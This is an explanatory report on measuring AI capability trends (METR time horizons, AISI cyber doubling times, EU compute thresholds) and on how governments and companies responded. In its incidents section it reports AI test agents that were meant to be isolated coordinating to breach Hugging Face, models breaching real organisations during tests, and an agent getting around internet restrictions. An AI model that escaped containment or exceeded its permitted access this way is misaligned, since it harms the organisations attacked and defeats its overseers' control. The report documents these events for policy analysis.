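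Within METR's suite, how long a task takes humans predicts quite well whether models fail it, so the first objection is too strong. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this relation task by task, using statistical methods from educational testing. They found it strong overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on the graph. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled it, the result almost matched METR's published line. The line may therefore measure ability well, but in somewhat misleading units.

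Marcus and Davis have a much better case for tasks outside the suite. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time is a poor guide to AI success in understanding video, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. According to the note on limitations, horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. So horizons vary with the kind of work, and for some kinds the measure doesn't work at all. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes to predict human times for new benchmarks from the models' own results, which would save a lot of money. But the method relies on a link between human time and AI difficulty, so it would be least trustworthy where that link is weak.

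### The end of the scale

By early 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks in METR's suite. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the expanded suite "nearly saturated" only about a month after its release. In May METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, but cautioned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend to predict when AI will reach a working week or year, follows METR's rule and leaves models with such readings out of the fit. This is sensible, but the trend may therefore miss the fastest recent progress or the first sign of a slowdown.

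METR responded on 20 November 2026 with new evaluations of public models, published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that called for judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff reportedly found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

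These results address the complaint that METR tested only tidy tasks, and partly confirm what critics expected METR to find. They can't yet show whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or only started from a lower level, because that would require testing several generations of models on the same tasks.

### The missing mechanism

Better data can't resolve the objection that nobody has explained why the horizon should keep doubling. Marcus calls the assumption that growth will continue the "trillion pound baby fallacy": a baby doubles its weight in four months, but no one expects it to keep doubling until college. He lists things that could stop the growth, including shortages of energy and chips and the difficulty of checking answers outside coding and mathematics, but he doesn't say when they might.

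*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes a simple mechanism for part of the pattern. If an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, its success rate halves with each additional stretch of h minutes:

p = 2^(−t/h)

If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours for Opus 4.6. METR's figure is just over one hour, so a constant rate looks too simple. In METR's tests, a more flexible version that lets the rate change during the task predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve. Even if the half-life model were correct, it would explain why long tasks are harder but not why the half-life keeps growing.

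The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports on METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which found that scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If METR is right, that use of AI could make the scores rise even faster.

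But outsiders can't check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam adds that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, think faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. The cause matters because spending can't outgrow the economy for long, whereas research that speeds up further research might continue until something else runs out.

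Small differences in such assumptions have large effects. According to the note on limitations, changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, for how much harder each successive doubling becomes, can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. No one has enough data to determine that parameter.

### Who gets to draw the line

Some objections concern the people behind the graph and how they published it. Marcus and Davis praise the technical paper as careful work but criticize METR for leaving out the paper's qualifications in its blog and tweets. In their sign-off, they say they miss "the days in which peer review was taken seriously". Witkin accuses METR of ignoring the sampling standards of the social sciences. Like Simpson's remark about Callendar, this accusation is partly about METR's standing and partly a sound technical point, which would be just as strong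 if a university had drawn the graph.

Disciplinary habit probably affected the reception of scaling laws more. The linguists and language researchers who doubted the laws had spent their careers on grammar and meaning, and the laws implied that a company with enough chips could do without much of that work. But many of them also gave testable reasons for their doubts, and some of those reasons held up.

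Doubts about time horizons don't divide neatly by profession either. The note's author says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5, while people who shared the graph online often treated each new point as exact. Thompson reports that another METR employee, Sydney Von Arx, complained that people were reading too much into the graph. This looks a lot like MacKenzie's certainty trough, with the makers somewhat doubtful, the users confident and the committed critics most doubtful.

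Academic statisticians have since treated the graph as an ordinary problem in their field. Nguyen and Fithian, of the University of California, Berkeley, offer better estimates where Witkin advised giving up. They also note that Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, has likened the graph to the Keeling curve. The comparison fits the role the graph might play in public debate better than it fits the data. Keeling convinced specialists quickly because he had removed most of the noise from his measurements of a physical quantity, whereas METR's error bars typically span a factor of two in each direction.

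## Policy records: what governments and companies did with AI trends

By early 2026, AI trend lines had appeared in official documents, and the British government was measuring some trends itself. These documents show that officials used the trends, but evidence that anyone acted on them has to come from laws, budgets and announcements, and from the reasons people gave for their decisions.

### A range from plateau to rapid acceleration

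The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. The series began after a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Over 100 experts guided the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is ultimately responsible for the text.

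Bengio and colleagues extrapolated openly in their section on capabilities by 2030. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown about fivefold a year and the training data 2.5-fold, while better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. METR's 80% time horizon was then about 30 minutes and doubling every seven months. From this trend, they projected that AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and of several days by 2030.

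This was the slowest of the available METR trends. Extrapolating it from 30 minutes in January 2026 gives about 45 minutes in early May, when METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. METR had enlarged its task suite in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, but a fourfold gap after four months suggests the official extrapolation was too cautious.

Bengio and colleagues also checked the trends against physical and financial limits. They cite an estimate that chip production could support a training run in 2030 with 100,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, ten times what the existing trend requires. They thought electricity would probably not stop the growth before 2030. They were less sure about money. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million, the next generation might cost $1–10 billion, and companies may stop paying if revenue doesn't follow.

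Having set out the trends, they declined to pick one future. Working with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, they described four scenarios for 2030 and called all of them plausible:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much help | Speed of passenger aircraft, flat after about 1960 |
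| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The range is wide because experts disagree about whether computing power and data will keep growing, and nobody knows how much AI will speed up AI research. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that six years' worth of progress would soon happen in two years. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

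Almost nothing that could happen by 2030 would contradict this range, so it has the same weakness as the IEA's scenarios. But it has no main scenario that readers could mistake for a forecast, and unlike the IPCC's 2007 sea-level table, it includes the alarming end. The scenarios have no probabilities, though, so a finance minister can't tell how much to spend on preparing for each.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so it can show that a trend was used but not that anyone acted on it. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes Bengio in its headline as saying that "the ball is in policymakers' hands". According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the organisers added shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

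### Doubling times from inside government

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, has tested leading AI models since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete without help, with a 50% success rate, was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called this doubling time an upper bound.

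The estimate soon fell. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by February 2026 its researchers had calculated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, this time for tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time. A department that had planned around a doubling time of eight months would have expected the horizon to grow 2.8-fold in a year, whereas a doubling time of 4.7 months implies 5.9-fold growth. Two newer models, the Mythos preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did better than either trend predicted.

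The measure has familiar weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the Mythos preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, because without the limit the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so that trend was fairly robust. However, the suite can't measure how far above it the newest models are.

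AISI told readers not to treat the *Trends Report* as a forecast and described its later curve as "not a future prediction". Yet it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare for the future. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers praised the *Trends Report* as "evidence, not speculation". This description is accurate, but it means officials have to extrapolate from the trends themselves.

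These results contributed to official advice, which businesses are free to ignore. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses, and urged organisations to invest in basic security immediately. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that cyber capabilities were advancing much faster than the government had expected.

Downing Street published AISI's most direct appeal to the head of government, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), on 30 November 2026. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI warned that using AI in AI research could greatly speed up progress as early as 2027, and that researchers lack reliable evidence that existing safety measures could control more powerful systems. AISI's evidence included a rise in the work that OpenAI's average researcher delegates to AI agents each day, from about half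 a working day's worth at the start of the year to nearly six working days' worth.

AISI acknowledged that it didn't know when or how much progress would speed up, and that many of the figures came from the companies themselves. In response, it planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

### A threshold of 10^25 operations

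The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so in 2023 the threshold separated the very largest models from the rest. It won't do so for long if training runs keep growing fivefold a year. Bengio and colleagues say that the largest runs had probably passed 10^26 operations by 2025 and could grow about 3,000-fold by 2030, which would put them at about 30,000 times the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, many models far behind the frontier will cross it too.

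Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. If the computing power needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a developer can match a model trained with 10^25 operations two years later using about 10^24, and stay below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues illustrate how training compute can mislead with GPT-5, which probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on many tests.

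They estimate that models could need 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030 if algorithms improve at the fastest rate in the current range. This looks too low, because that rate is sixfold a year, which would cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 1,300 over four years. A cut of 10 to 100 times fits improvements of about two- to threefold a year. If the fastest rate is right, a fixed threshold will miss capable models much sooner than they suggest.

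Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. A good argument for keeping it fixed is that a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when bigger models are built. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so that standard changes every few months.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Raising the threshold tenfold would offset only about 17 months of growth in the largest training runs. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as its test results and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

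Legislators could instead have made the threshold rise automatically, say fivefold a year. That would have built a trend extrapolation into the law, and if the growth in training runs stopped, the threshold would soon be too high to cover any model. The EU's approach is safer in this respect, as long as the Commission makes the adjustments.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the American research organisation RAND, says that thresholds based on computing power appeal to officials because computing power is comparatively easy to observe. It also warns that these thresholds are crude and could encourage developers to stay just below them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI nevertheless uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and requires a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definition.

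### What companies did with the same curves

Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Data centres are the main reason for the increase, though not all of the spending is for AI. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade, according to the RAND review.

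The RAND review treats spending on this scale as an implicit forecast that AI will keep improving, but also gives reasons to doubt that interpretation. The firms that invest the most are often the ones making the boldest claims, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. They may invest because they fear falling behind a competitor, or because they have a lot of cash and few comparably attractive uses for it. Many data centres also serve customers who are paying for AI now.

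A company could reasonably invest in AI while thinking that the trend will probably fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a data centre costs 100 and brings in 400 if AI keeps improving, but nothing if it doesn't. Building it pays if the chance of continued improvement is above 25%. If a company that doesn't build would also lose 200 of its existing business to competitors if AI keeps improving, the threshold falls to about 17%.

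Governments have different incentives from companies, because a company that invests in a successful technology keeps much of the profit, while a government that prevents an accident has little visible evidence of its success. Companies can also adjust faster. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that Amazon had raised its spending plan for the year to about $220 billion and that Alphabet had raised its plan to $195–205 billion. A legislature may need years to pass a law and can't easily revise it every quarter.

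If the investment fails, shareholders bear much of the loss, but perhaps not all of it. Bengio and colleagues cite a median expert forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Power companies have to build for that demand in advance. If it doesn't arrive, their other customers could end up paying for idle plants, as they did after the reactor cancellations of the 1970s and 1980s. Many investors can make the same bad bet, as happened in the optical-fibre boom of the 1990s.

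Governments can err by acting too early as well as too late. The RAND review observes that the harms of premature rules, such as research that nobody pursues, are spread out and hard to see, while a disaster after inaction is obvious. This difference should make governments too quick to regulate, but most moved slowly in 2025 and 2026. Competition with other countries and pressure from the industry are plausible reasons.

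### From trend lines to incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

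The table shows these incidents alongside the main trend publications and decisions.

| Date | Event | Type of event, or main basis for decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | METR reports time horizons doubling every seven months | Trend publication |
| September 2025 | California enacts its frontier AI law | Expected risks |
| Late 2025 | AISI reports cyber horizons doubling every eight months | Trend publication |
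| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act on frontier AI | Expected risks |
| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears | Trend publication |
| May 2026 | AISI publishes the 4.7-month estimate | Trend publication |
| July 2026 | AI agents breach Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses other breaches | Incidents |
| July 2026 | EU postpones some AI Act duties | Neither |
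| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Incident |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development | Trend |
| September 2026 | White House reportedly asks companies to withhold models from British testers | Neither |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Incidents |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Neither in its terms |
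| October 2026 | UK announces new AI security measures | Incidents and expected risks |
| November 2026 | METR publishes new evaluations | Trend publication |
| November 2026 | AISI plans voluntary standards | Trend |

OpenAI's pauses were the quickest and most costly responses, and both followed incidents. Axios reported in August that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and would rewrite its safety rules. In September it stopped training its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions five days earlier, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Neither report attributes the pause to a trend.

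Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came closer to acting on a trend. In an essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Neither company committed to a particular pace of development.

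The White House accord of 29 September also let the companies decide how fast to develop AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit and the Associated Press. None of its terms depends on how fast AI improves. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents helped prompt the accord, though President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

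The British measures of 12 October respond both to past incidents and to the expected growth in AI's power. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* presents plans to contain rogue AI agents as a response to cases in which models had hacked organisations during testing. Ministers also planned to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that Narayan argued for acting now because failures could become far more serious as AI grows more powerful. His argument assumes that this growth will continue but doesn't depend on a particular doubling time.

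The state laws are the best evidence that legislators can act before a disaster. California and New York adopted theirs before the July attacks, in response to risks that legislators expected as models grew more capable. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a company to slow down.

In the month of the attacks, the EU, by contrast, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. The delay didn't remove the threshold of 10^25 operations, which belongs to a separate set of rules for models. But it shows that a steeper capability trend doesn't necessarily speed up regulation.

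Of the nine decisions in the table, leaving aside Amodei's call, only AISI's plan for voluntary standards relied mainly on measured trends. Three responded at least partly to incidents. This is a small, hand-picked set, and officials may have had reasons they didn't state. Trends may have influenced the other decisions indirectly, since an incident looks more alarming to someone who already expects AI to become more capable.

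Earlier evidence also suggests that a visible event can change officials' views when years of steady growth have not. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and a similar number a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The increase is too large to be sampling error, but Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT.

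More interest didn't always produce laws. Hatz and colleagues note that US state legislators introduced 191 AI-related bills in 2023, and 14 became law that year. Just over half of the local officials felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI.

The RAND review suggests that decision-makers underuse forecasts because forecasts seldom show how a policy choice would change the outcome. A minister who learns that time horizons double every seven months still doesn't know whether an audit requirement would prevent an attack. An incident is easier to act on because it reveals a specific failure, such as a test environment that agents can escape. However, policymakers who respond to incidents tend to write rules against the last accident rather than prepare for more capable systems.

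At the end of 2026, the main obstacle to binding AI rules in the United States was political. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump strongly opposed both slowing development and binding regulation. The November elections left the Democrats with at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for an AI law, its supporters would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

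Wiblin, who favours stronger rules, also cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. If that figure is right, the refusal to regulate doesn't simply reflect public opinion.

### When waiting makes sense

Governments have a reasonable case for waiting. AISI's published doubling time nearly halved between its two estimates, and the newest models then exceeded what its tests could measure. A rule based on the first figure would have been out of date within months. According to the RAND review, premature rules could also favour large companies that can afford to comply, and hinder open-source developers and defensive uses of AI.

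AI capabilities can also arrive well before their effects. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI systems as accurate as doctors in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. The RAND review therefore suggests that governments can base changes to employment policy on observed job losses and wages, but should build the necessary programmes in advance, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years.

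Waiting is riskier when a trend is fast. The 1983 case for waiting to act on carbon dioxide depended on a doubling being many decades away. If a law on AI takes two years to pass, AI's cyber time horizon will grow eightfold at AISI's slower rate and about 34-fold at its faster one. New evidence about AI arrives much faster than it did for climate, but it helps only if officials can respond before the next models appear.

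One compromise is to agree in advance what evidence would justify action, though that evidence can be hard to define. The RAND review suggests reassessing plans if AI systems "substantially" automate more than half of AI research. According to Inc. Russia, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, while AI was substantially involved in over 90% of the company's research. Depending on which figure they used, officials could conclude that Anthropic had already passed the threshold or was only about halfway to it.

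Governments can avoid some of this difficulty by investing in measures useful in all four OECD scenarios, such as hiring experts and testing models. A government that waits for better evidence also needs access to the models that would provide it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models.

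That weakness became clear in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was testing the latest models again by 12 October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Parliament could make such tests a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would impose little burden if AI progress stalls and be valuable if it accelerates. But Parliament would have little power over an American company that used its best models only internally or was willing to give up its British customers.
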